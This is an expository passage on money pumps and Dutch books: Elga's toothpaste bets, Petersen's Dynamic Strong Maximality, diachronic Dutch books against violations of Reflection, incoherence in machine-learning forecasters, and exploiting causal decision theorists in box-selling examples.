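Gaps can also come from beliefs. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think that no exact probability is right for the next object being toothpaste, and that a rational person might have a range, say 10% to 80%. Elga argues against this view with two bets on a proposition H, which could be that the next object is toothpaste. You know that you will be offered the bets one right after the other and that your opinion about H won't change in between.

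| Bets accepted | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Against H only | lose $10 | win $15 |
| On H only | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

If your probability for H is p, the bet against H has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60%. The bet on H has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%. Every exact probability is below 60% or above 40%, so you will accept at least one of the bets.

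If your probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of the bet against H ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the bet on H from −$7.50 to $10. It seems that you may refuse each bet. But if you refuse both, you are sure to be $5 worse off than if you had accepted both, whatever the stranger pulled out. This is a sure loss, although nobody has taken your money. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities.

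Isaac Levi's theory allows an agent to refuse both bets, and he accepted this consequence. Elga finds it absurd, but admits that he has no further argument and can only ask readers to picture such an agent. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his claim. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions.

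Elga had also listed the worst-probability rule among those that let an agent refuse both bets. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) withdrew this objection for agents that look ahead, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. We can check this with the same range.

1. If the agent had accepted the bet against H, also accepting the bet on H would give it $5 for certain. Refusing would leave it with a bet worth −$5 at the worst probability, so it would accept.
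2. If it had refused the bet against H, the bet on H alone would be worth −$7.50 at the worst probability, so it would refuse that too.
3. The first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, and the agent accepts both bets.

This agent avoids exploitation because its rule gives every bet a single value, so it can compare any two bets. But an agent using the same rule paid to avoid the news in the coin example.

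Another reply is that refusing the first bet should narrow your range to 60%–80%, which would lead you to accept the second. Elga objects that your choices aren't evidence about the stranger's bag, so you would have to change your opinion without learning anything new, like someone who becomes confident of rain because they put on a poncho.

Or you could leave your beliefs alone and plan to accept the second bet whenever you refuse the first. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the bet against H and is now offered the bet on H. In the other, she is offered only the bet on H. Her beliefs and the consequences of each choice are the same in both, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept the bet in one situation but not in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans very implausible.

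### Remembering what one has turned down

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that agents with gaps can avoid these losses by never accepting an option they like less than one they have turned down. In the two-step pump, someone who has traded the apple for the orange would then refuse the apple less five cents. They may end up with either fruit, but they never lose the five cents. In Elga's case, someone who has refused the bet against H has given up a certain $5. Refusing the bet on H too would leave them with nothing, which is worse than the $5, so they accept that bet.

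This rule need not make an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows the offers in advance. Suppose the agent has turned down A and can now have X or Y. The rule excludes X because the agent prefers A to X. Choosing Y would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then it would also prefer A to Y, so both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

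In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule removes the danger the agent was paying to avoid. After refusing the apple less five cents, the agent won't take the apple less ten cents. If it later refuses the orange, it won't take the orange less five cents. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the apple or the orange without a fee. The agent prefers the apple to the apple less five cents, and it doesn't prefer the apple less five cents to the orange. By Gustafsson's own precautionary reasoning, it should now refuse to pay.

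The agent needs foresight as well as the rule, because it can also do badly at the first offer, before it has turned anything down. Suppose a trader will offer you an orange for your apple, and then an apple plus five cents for the orange. If you refuse every swap between things you can't compare, you keep the plain apple and miss the five cents. John Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with an agent that would never swap mushroom pizza for anchovy or the reverse. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he retracts this view and argues that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy.

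In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves that agents cannot be exploited this way if they follow a choice rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences. It then picks any of these that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another of the plans it was considering. In the example with the extra five cents, the agent would plan to get either the orange or the apple plus five cents, and would never plan to keep the plain apple.

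The proof does not even need transitive preferences. It assumes only that there is no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers one of them to the next. Under this condition, Petersen shows that:

- when nothing is left to chance, even a myopic agent can't be forced into a sure loss, though it may still stumble into one;
- a naive agent that follows the rule never ends up with a dominated plan, even when chance is involved, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it;
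- a sophisticated agent that follows the rule is safe even without that restriction, whereas a similar rule that ignores earlier points doesn't always protect it.

The rule only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose something it likes less than another available option. But the rule requires some memory. Suppose two people each hold an orange, one because they gave up an apple for it and the other because it was a gift. If a trader offers each of them an apple in exchange for the orange plus five cents, the first must refuse and the second may accept. Someone who forgot giving up the apple could therefore lose five cents. The agent doesn't have to remember every offer, since storing a plan would work equally well.

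### Is the rule a reason or just a habit?

Gustafsson replied to this proposal online that his objection was never about memory. In his view, a person who holds the orange and remembers the apple still has no reason to reject the apple minus five cents, because nothing they can now get is better. He regards the rule as a form of resolute choice that he had already criticised, and it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability. He adds that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot justify the rule, since completing one's preferences would also avoid them.

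Part of Gustafsson's case against resolute choice doesn't apply here. An agent with cyclic preferences that resolves to keep A must refuse C even though it prefers C, whereas someone who keeps the orange gives up nothing they prefer. Gustafsson agrees that keeping the orange is not irrational. The rule may be just a habit of breaking ties one way, but that is enough to keep the trader from getting paid. Completing one's preferences requires more, because one would have to rank the apple and the orange, or settle on an exact probability for the toothpaste, perhaps without any basis for doing so.

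*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. They ask only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without contradiction. If a coherent ranking must be complete and transitive, Petersen's condition on cycles is equivalent to coherent extendibility.

Another worry is that an agent following the rule might, over many trades, come to behave as if it had complete preferences. For example, after swapping the apple for the orange, it acts as though it preferred the orange to the apple less five cents. This matters because some designs for AI systems that accept being shut down, including one by Thornley, rely on incomplete preferences.

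Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He argues that if the agent knows which choices it may face, or has probabilities for them, following the rule leaves its original range of acceptable plans intact. If it meets choices it had never considered, the gaps in its preferences can start to close, but only if those choices include new options. The number of options it can't compare with one another permanently limits how far the gaps can close. These results concern what the agent could have chosen at the outset. An observer who sees only what it does after picking a plan may still be unable to tell it apart from an agent with complete preferences.

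## Can an agent's changing beliefs be turned into a sure loss?

An agent can have exact probabilities, rank all its options, and still lose money because of how it changes its beliefs. A bookmaker sells the agent a bet at today's odds, then buys it back for less once the agent's odds have changed.

### Two rules for changing one's mind

Suppose a football fan thinks their team's best striker has a 50% chance of being fit to play. The fan gives the team a 60% chance of winning if the striker is fit and 20% if not, which makes 40% overall. Let E be the proposition that the striker is fit and H the proposition that the team wins. The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is P(H and E) ÷ P(E). For the fan this is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

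*Conditionalization* is the rule that when you learn E and nothing else, your new probability for H should be your old P(H | E). The fan should move from 40% to 60% on hearing that the striker is fit.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle in 1984, which he called *Reflection*. It concerns what you believe now about your own later beliefs. If P is your probability today and P′ your probability tomorrow, Reflection requires that

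P(H | P′(H) = k) = k.

On the supposition that you will give H probability k tomorrow, you should give it probability k now. So today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. For example, a fan who starts at 40% and conditionalizes has equal chances of ending up at 60% or 20%, which average to 40%.

Agents that know their own probabilities and are sure they will conditionalize satisfy Reflection. An agent that expects to change its beliefs in some other way can violate it. Suppose our fan takes bad news seriously but ignores good news. The fan's probability drops to 20% if the striker is unfit, but stays at 40% if the striker is fit. These later probabilities average 30%, although the fan's probability today is 40%.

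### Buying at sixty cents and selling at forty

David Lewis worked out how to turn such a pattern into a sure loss, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. Lewis's method is a *diachronic* Dutch book, in which the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. It works against the fan as follows.

1. Before the news, the fan buys a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the team wins. The bookmaker will refund the price if the striker is unfit. This is a fair price for someone who thinks P(H | E) is 0.6.
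2. The fan also pays $0.10 for a ticket that pays $0.20 if the striker is fit, which is fair at 50%.
3. If the striker turns out to be fit, the bookmaker offers $0.40 for the first ticket. The fan now gives the team a 40% chance, so this price is fair too.

| | Striker fit | Striker unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the team | −$0.60 | $0 (refunded) |
| Ticket on the striker | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Sale of the first ticket | +$0.40 | no offer |
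| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The result of the match makes no difference, because by then the fan no longer has a ticket on it. Buying and reselling the first ticket costs the fan 20 cents, but only if the striker is fit. With the second ticket, the fan loses the same amount whether or not the striker is fit. Skyrms (1993) gives the general formula in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*: for each dollar the ticket pays, the agent loses the gap between its conditional probability and its later probability, multiplied by the probability of E. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents. If the later probability were too high, the bookmaker would buy first and sell afterwards.

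No bookmaker can do this to an agent that conditionalizes. After hearing about the striker, such an agent would sell the ticket for 60 cents, the same price at which it would trade the refundable ticket beforehand. As Skyrms explains, the bookmaker can therefore gain nothing by betting later that it couldn't gain by betting today. And no finite set of bets made today can guarantee a loss for an agent whose probabilities obey the usual axioms.

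The argument assumes that the agent has a fixed rule for updating and that the bookmaker knows it. If nobody can predict how the agent will change its mind, the bookmaker doesn't know which bets to offer first. Skyrms accepts that the argument doesn't show that an agent must have such a rule. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), which uses the same kind of betting argument, likewise notes that coherence requires conditionalizing only under further assumptions.

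### What if the agent sees the book coming?

A fan who looks ahead can see that buying the tickets will lead to the resale and a loss of ten cents. Following Isaac Levi, Maher (1992) argued in *Diachronic Rationality* that such an agent would decline the first bets and lose nothing. The betting argument therefore fails to show that people who violate Reflection are willing to accept a sure loss.

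This defence assumes that the bookmaker goes away after a refusal. Rabinowicz shows what happens if the bookmaker stays, in the paper that introduced the persistent trader. His agent thinks there is a 1/5 chance that its confidence in H will fall to 1/2. On the supposition that this fall will occur, it is now 3/4 confident of H. The bookmaker offers two bets today. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if the fall occurs. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if the fall doesn't occur. After a fall, the bookmaker offers to buy back the second bet for 10. An agent that accepts every offer loses 1 whether or not the fall occurs. If it doesn't occur, the agent loses the 1 it paid for the first bet and gets a refund on the second. If it does occur, the agent gains 4 on the first bet but loses 5 by reselling the second.

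Rabinowicz's bookmaker is persistent, meaning that the bookmaker makes the third offer even if the agent refuses the first two. The bookmaker also adds a small reward ε for each bet the agent accepts, but the three rewards total less than 1. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the third offer.

1. If its confidence falls to 1/2, it will think that a bet paying 20 is worth 10. With the reward added, it will sell, whether or not it bought anything earlier.
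2. By its present lights that would be a bad sale, worth 10 − (3/4 × 20) + ε, or −5 + ε. But refusing today's bets won't prevent it.
3. Today's bets are fair at its present probabilities, and each comes with a reward. It therefore buys both, although it knows that it will end up with a certain loss.

Skyrms had made the same point in 1993, as Rabinowicz acknowledges in a note, and concluded that "seeing it coming" does not help. We can see why by working out what refusing the early tickets would cost the fan. If the striker is fit, the bookmaker will still offer the fan $0.40 for a promise to pay $1 if the team wins, and the fan will accept.

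| What the fan does | Fit, team wins | Fit, team doesn't win | Unfit | Average by the fan's present odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the tickets, then sells | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Refuses the tickets, then sells | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| Refuses everything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The early tickets work like insurance against the fan's own later sale. They replace a gamble that loses ten cents on average with a certain loss of ten cents, so even a tiny reward makes them worth buying. The fan would do better to refuse every trade, but expects to make the later sale anyway.

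In Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, the argument assumes even less than backward induction does. The agent only has to believe that today's choice won't affect the later offer or its response to that offer. Buying the early bets is then better by two rewards, whatever the agent does later. One objection to the persistent trader's pump against cyclic preferences was that a refusal might change what the agent expects of itself. That objection has less force here because the later sale looks attractive on its own, and the agent doesn't need to decide whether its refusal was a mistake.

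Skyrms shows that the bookmaker's threat to return can be credible. A bookmaker who starts with the fan's probabilities and conditionalizes will think the team has a 60% chance once the striker is fit. A ticket on the team is then a bargain at $0.40, whatever the fan did earlier. However, the bookmaker is sure of a profit only if the fan bought the early tickets. Otherwise the bookmaker is gambling on the match and may lose $0.40.

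A persistent bookmaker could also skip the early tickets and charge the fan to prevent the later offer. If the fan expects the later sale to cost ten cents on average, paying nine cents now to avoid it seems worthwhile. Similarly, in another pump, an ambiguity-averse agent pays to cancel an announcement. The fan could have kept the nine cents by refusing both offers.

Levi's reply to Skyrms resembles the defence that an agent in the upfront pump never had the option of keeping A for free. At the first offer, the fan can predict the later sale but not choose it, so refusing everything is not yet an option. Levi compares the loss to a tax on certain attitudes, and such a tax doesn't make the attitudes irrational. A resolute agent would avoid the loss by buying the early tickets and then declining to sell, though it would have to turn down a price it had come to think was fair.

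### Good reasons to distrust one's later beliefs

The fan seems to be making a mistake by ignoring good news, but some people have good reasons to violate Reflection. In Maher's example, you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks you would be certain that you could. If you know you will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires you to be certain now that you will be able to drive safely afterwards. Your present doubt is more sensible, even if someone else is going to make you drink.

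Maher's second example is a drug that makes people certain how a coin will land, without making them any better at predicting it. You can bet on either side, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. Without the drug you wouldn't bet, since you would have an even chance of winning and would lose 50 cents on average. If you followed Reflection, you would take the drug, because you would trust the certainty it produces and expect to win $1, but in fact it would just make you bet at random.

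Persuasion, like a drug, can change your beliefs in a way you shouldn't trust. Maher imagines asking a man called Persi how he is going to toss a coin. You should trust the belief you will have after talking to him if he can make the coin land as he likes and will answer truthfully, but not if he has no idea how it will land and is very persuasive. Maher suggests that to regard a change of belief as learning is to satisfy Reflection with regard to it. On this view, Reflection describes what it is to trust a future belief, but it doesn't require us to trust every belief we expect to have.

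Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection by comparing a probability judgement to a promise. Someone who says "I might not marry you even if I promise to" undermines their own promise, and he thought that doubting one's own future judgements was similar. Maher answers that a person who doubts a future judgement is declining to endorse a commitment they may later make, rather than expecting to break one. They are like someone who says now that it would be foolish to promise to marry you. Van Fraassen (1995) acknowledged that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would impair his judgement. He then gave a new argument for Reflection that did not rely on Dutch books.

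The Dutch book works just as well against a person who has good reason to distrust their later beliefs. The bookmaker's calculation uses only the gap between the two probabilities and the chance that it will appear, so it is the same whichever belief is at fault. The loss therefore doesn't show which belief to change. The fan should start listening to good news, and the drinker should give someone else the car keys. Becoming confident now about driving drunk would protect the drinker from the bookmaker, but it would risk a crash, which is much worse than losing the bets. Skyrms agrees that rationality doesn't require coherence whatever the consequences.

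Rabinowicz also applies his comparison with a married couple to beliefs. If the wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about H, a bookmaker can sell her the two early bets and buy the third from him, and the couple is sure to lose. The comparison works better here than for cyclic preferences because the agent's earlier and later stages actually disagree.

Philosophers have tried to keep Lewis's argument for conditionalization while rejecting the argument for Reflection. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the diachronic Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that don't. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test is too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes that an agent is incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of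 the claims involved. By that standard, the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms succeeds and the one for Reflection fails, but whether any succeeds for conditionalization remains open.

### How much can the bookmaker take?

In *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, Hellman and Pintér (2024) define a money pump as a contract that an agent now expects to lose money on but will think is worth at least nothing, whatever it learns. The agent would pay to get rid of the contract today and take it back for free tomorrow. Hellman and Pintér prove that, for a given set of possible later beliefs, no money pump exists exactly when the agent's present probabilities are a weighted average of the later ones.

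An agent can still face a sure loss when each present probability lies between the lowest and highest later ones. In their example, the agent gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. It will learn whether the third is true, and if it is not, will give the first two probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Every event's present probability is within the later range. But the agent now rules out the second possibility, so it expects to lose ten cents on a contract that costs it $1 if the first possibility is true and pays it $9 if the second is. If it learns that the third possibility is false, it will value this contract at 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $9, which is zero.

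Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how large the loss can be. They study computer models that make forecasts and revise them when new data arrive. They compare each model's current forecast with the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next update. They measure the gap by the *total variation distance* D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to the same event. D is 0 if the forecasts are identical and 1 if they have no possibilities in common. For the fan, the probability of a win is 40% now and 30% on average later, so D is 0.1.

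Reason and colleagues prove that the largest certain loss is D/(1 + D) of the agent's initial wealth. If the fan has $100, the bookmaker can take $9.09. The construction uses three trades, with a stake of S dollars.

1. Before the news, the fan buys a ticket that pays S if the team wins, for 0.40 × S.
2. At the same time, the fan sells a contract that will pay S multiplied by the fan's own later probability of a win. The fan expects this probability to be 0.30 on average, so the price is 0.30 × S.
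3. After the news, the bookmaker buys from the fan a ticket that pays S if the team wins, at the fan's new price. This is exactly the amount the fan owes on the contract, so the two payments cancel.

The two tickets on the match also cancel, and the fan has lost 0.10 × S. The bookmaker wants S to be as large as possible, but Reason and colleagues require the agent's wealth to cover the most it could owe on everything it has sold, without counting the tickets it holds. After the third trade, the fan has $100 − 0.10 × S and might owe S, so the largest permitted stake is $100 ÷ 1.1, or $90.91.

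To show that no other set of fair trades causes a larger sure loss, suppose the agent is certain to lose a share L of its wealth. The loss can be at most D times the difference between the best and worst results of the agent's early bets. Because the agent must be able to cover all its debts, that difference is at most 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives L ≤ D/(1 + D).

Even when D is 1, a single update can cost the agent at most half its wealth, but losses can accumulate. If the fan made the same mistake before ten matches and the bookmaker took the maximum each time, the fan would have about $39 left. The calculation assumes that the agent accepts any trade at its current price, as a myopic agent would. An agent with foresight might refuse the early trades, unless it expected the bookmaker to return anyway.

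### When does the inconsistency affect decisions?

Most forecasting models in machine learning only approximate conditionalization, because exact updating takes too much computation. Their probabilities can add up correctly at every moment and still shift predictably, so this problem differs from the simultaneous Dutch books one might make against a language model. Reason and colleagues tested whether such shifts matter when a model chooses which data to collect next, but their test involved no bets against the models.

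The models chose data by estimating how much each option would reduce their uncertainty about a later prediction. One formula measures this reduction from the uncertainty of the current forecast, and another from the uncertainty of the average later forecast. The two formulas always agree for a coherent model. In simulated tasks with eight kinds of approximate model, the formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, compared with none under exact conditionalization.

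The choice of formula could matter a great deal. In one experiment, a simple approximate model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more. It learned less with the first formula than it would have by choosing at random, but with the second it did almost as well as a model that chose by exact conditionalization.

But a large inconsistency doesn't always change a decision. If a model's forecasts will shift by about the same amount whatever data it collects, its ranking of the options stays much the same. Reason and colleagues found that their measure of incoherence predicted how much the first formula distorted the comparison between options, but not the loss from a changed choice, which depended on how accurate the model was. Two of the eight models were about equally incoherent, yet the formulas disagreed in 80% of one model's decisions and 26% of the other's, and the loss from each disagreement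 was more than eight times as large for the first model.

A more accurate model can also be less coherent. TabPFN, a model for data in tables, made the most accurate forecasts on seven of eight real datasets. On every dataset that involved sorting items into categories, it was at least about ten times as incoherent as a standard approximation that was usually less accurate. A bookmaker who knew how both models update could take a larger share of wealth from the one with the bigger gap D, even if its forecasts were better.

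## Can an agent that maximises expected utility be exploited?

An agent that maximises expected utility has none of the faults that money pumps exploit. It can rank all its options, its ranking contains no cycles, and it obeys the independence axiom. If it also conditionalizes, no bookmaker can profit from the way its beliefs change.

We can also argue directly that such an agent can't be exploited, as long as its tastes stay the same and it foresees its own choices. At the last offer, it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Because it conditionalizes, its later valuations average out to its present ones, so it agrees in advance with the choice it will make in each situation. The same is true at each earlier offer, so the agent follows a plan with the highest expected utility available. A plan that left it worse off than some alternative, whatever happened, would have a lower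 expected utility than that alternative, so the agent would never follow it.

Agents that violate the axioms cannot always be money-pumped. Gustafsson finds money pumps for violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for the last axiom, *continuity*. Someone violates continuity if they would like a second candy bar but would not accept any risk of death to get it, however small. This person would pay as much to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death as to remove a one-in-a-million risk. A trader can therefore charge them the full amount for removing a minuscule risk, but they still get a slightly lower risk of death in return.

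The argument that coherent agents are safe assumes that the agent values a purchase the same way when predicting it as when making it, and that the series has a last offer.

### Two ways to work out expected utility

Philosophers disagree about how to calculate expected utility when a choice is evidence about the world. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

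In *evidential decision theory*, an act is worth what you should expect to get on learning that you had done it. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box.

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* values an act by what it causes. Its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both gives it $1,000 more whatever they contain, so it takes both.

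Causal agents usually leave with less money, which evidential theorists count against them. Causal theorists reply that the predictor put less money in front of these agents, who then took all of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a stronger case, in which a causal agent loses money even though it could decline to play and lose nothing. Newcomb's problem isn't such a case, because a causal agent expects the opaque box to be empty and so wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

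### Two boxes at a dollar each

In their example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take.

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes box 1 | empty | $3 |
| Buyer takes box 2 | $3 | empty |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

Both of them believe that the prediction is 75% likely to be right, so whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of holding $3. Buying therefore loses 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), and an evidential agent declines.

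A causal agent ignores what its choice would reveal about the prediction. Suppose it assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₀ to the three predictions in the table before it chooses. In its view, box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so it buys.

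Once it has paid, the agent agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents. It could have predicted that it would think so. The seller might therefore try to make the loss certain by letting the agent cancel the purchase for a small fee. But a causal agent that expected to cancel might not buy the box at all.

### Paying twenty cents to be spared the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add a decision before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer knows all this and can't commit in advance to what it will choose on Tuesday.

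1. On Tuesday, a causal agent would buy one of the boxes.
2. On Monday it knows this, although it may not know which box it will buy. It treats its own purchase like any other future event and expects the box to be worth 75 cents.
3. Refusing to pay therefore means losing 25 cents on average. Paying costs 20 cents, so it pays.

The agent is certain to lose 20 cents, and it would have lost nothing by declining both offers. As in the upfront pump, it pays to avoid a choice that it expects to make later. But this agent's only preference is for more money. It loses because on Monday it treats the coming purchase as evidence about the boxes, and on Tuesday it doesn't. The argument that coherent agents are safe assumes that the agent's Monday and Tuesday valuations agree.

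Only the choice on Tuesday has to follow causal decision theory. An evidential agent that expected to become a causal agent overnight would also pay on Monday. The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer, because an independent predictor could fill the boxes and close them before giving them to her.

### Is the loss itself the problem?

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, uses a similar example, but his argument doesn't depend on the loss. An agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and take either an envelope with $40 or one of two closed boxes. The boxes hold $100 in total. A reliable predictor has put all of it in the box it expects the agent to leave, or $50 in each if it expects the agent to take the envelope.

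In Room 2, a causal agent would take a box. Whatever probabilities it assigns, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. But an agent that knows it will choose this way expects to find its box empty, so it enters Room 1 and accepts $35.

Spencer argues that a rational agent must prefer a decision in which it knows how to get $40 to one that can give it only $35. The agent here prefers the $35 decision because it needs protection from its own later choice. In his view, a rational agent never needs such protection.

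He denies that a sure loss over several choices is enough to show that an agent is irrational, and gives an example based on one by Arif Ahmed. A transparent box holds $10. A second, opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

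| Choices | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet on the predictor | +$75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet against | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet against | +$135 | −$65 |

The agent thinks the predictor is 90% reliable, so it knows that it will bet on the predictor. If it considers the $50 and the debt equally likely, then by causal reasoning taking only the opaque box is worth −$25 on average, while taking both guarantees a $15 loss. It therefore takes both, although it could have guaranteed a $25 gain.

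Spencer thinks each of these choices is rational, and compares the agent's earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This defence doesn't apply to the example with the rooms. If the agent considers the two boxes in Room 2 equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value every choice there at $40 or more, yet the agent still takes $35.

### Could the buyer be unpredictable?

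Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance. This answers a possible objection from causal theorists, that nobody can predict a causal agent well enough to set up the sale. If the seller's accuracy is ½ + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in a box that she expects the buyer to leave. With 55% accuracy, she could use $2.10. A causal agent would then value at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box it buys would be worth only 94.5 cents on average.

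People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict its choice perfectly.

The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to take, but causal decision theory never requires this, since a coin toss can't be worth more than the better of the two boxes. If one box always held an extra cent, the buyer might have no reason to toss the coin. A seller who could see the toss could also threaten to empty both boxes if it happened. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a buyer following causal decision theory would go back to picking a box itself.

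A buyer might also decline because it dislikes risk. In *Risk averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon defends causal theorists in this way against Spencer's example, where a cautious agent could take the $40 envelope, but adds that risk aversion can't help in every such case. Risk aversion would be a poor defence against a very accurate seller. If she were 99% accurate, she could promise to put $90 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. The causal agent would think it had at least an even chance of winning $90 for a dollar, which few people would refuse, but the box it bought would be worth 90 cents on average.

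### Choices that stay good once made

Some causal theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once you suppose that you will make it. This rules out buying either box. If you suppose that you will buy box 1, the seller probably foresaw it, so box 2 looks better. Declining isn't ratifiable either, because if you suppose that you will decline, both boxes probably hold $3, so buying one looks better. Without an unpredictable coin, none of the three options is ratifiable.

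Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, applies a related idea to another of Ahmed's examples, in which an agent decides whether to press a button and then bets on the predictor. Schwarz argues that as the agent deliberates and leans towards a choice, it should become more confident that the predictor foresaw that choice. It should settle in a state that further deliberation would not change. If there are several such states, Schwarz prefers the one with the highest value.

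This also works for Spencer's example with the $50 debt. An agent that has settled on the opaque box alone is 90% confident that the box holds $50. It expects to gain 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125, or $55, which is better than losing $15. Taking both boxes is stable too, but worse, so the agent avoids the sure loss. Schwarz says a theory that allows any stable choice might still permit the loss, but he is not sure.

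The remedy doesn't stop the buyer from buying one of the two boxes. A buyer that is equally inclined towards each box has no reason to favour either, and by causal reasoning it still values each at least 50 cents above its price. It will therefore buy one, and the seller will predict its choice correctly three times out of four.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that causal theorists could drop exact probabilities instead. A buyer might consider one set of probabilities on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. If it values each box by the worse of the two, it buys neither. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gives it $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. But Elga and Gustafsson's ambiguity-averse agents follow the same worst-probability rule, and it leads them to pay to avoid information, so the buyer would be vulnerable in that way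 instead.

### Choosing a whole plan

If the buyer chose a plan for both days and kept to it, it would not pay on Monday, because refusing and then buying nothing is 20 cents better than paying, whatever the boxes hold. However, by causal reasoning the best plan is to refuse on Monday and buy a box on Tuesday. That plan loses 25 cents on average, compared with the certain loss of 20 cents from paying.

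Planning also makes the agent's choices depend on when it faced its first decision. Suppose a predictor scans your brain on Friday and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If you had a trivial decision on Thursday, such as whether to eat a peppermint, you could have made a plan then, when it could still affect the scan, and the best plan would have been to take one box. If your rule is to follow the plan you would have made at your first decision, you will take one box on Saturday, but only because you had a decision to make on Thursday. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask how the rule should apply if the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay from their joint account.

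Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, proposes a causal theory that values present and future acts in the same way. An agent following this theory would enter Room 2 in Spencer's example, as Spencer's principle requires. But Rothfus also shows that the theory doesn't satisfy the principle in every case. Spencer rejects such theories for a different reason. He thinks an agent outside the two rooms can choose which room to enter, but not yet what to do inside.

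### Do evidential agents do better?

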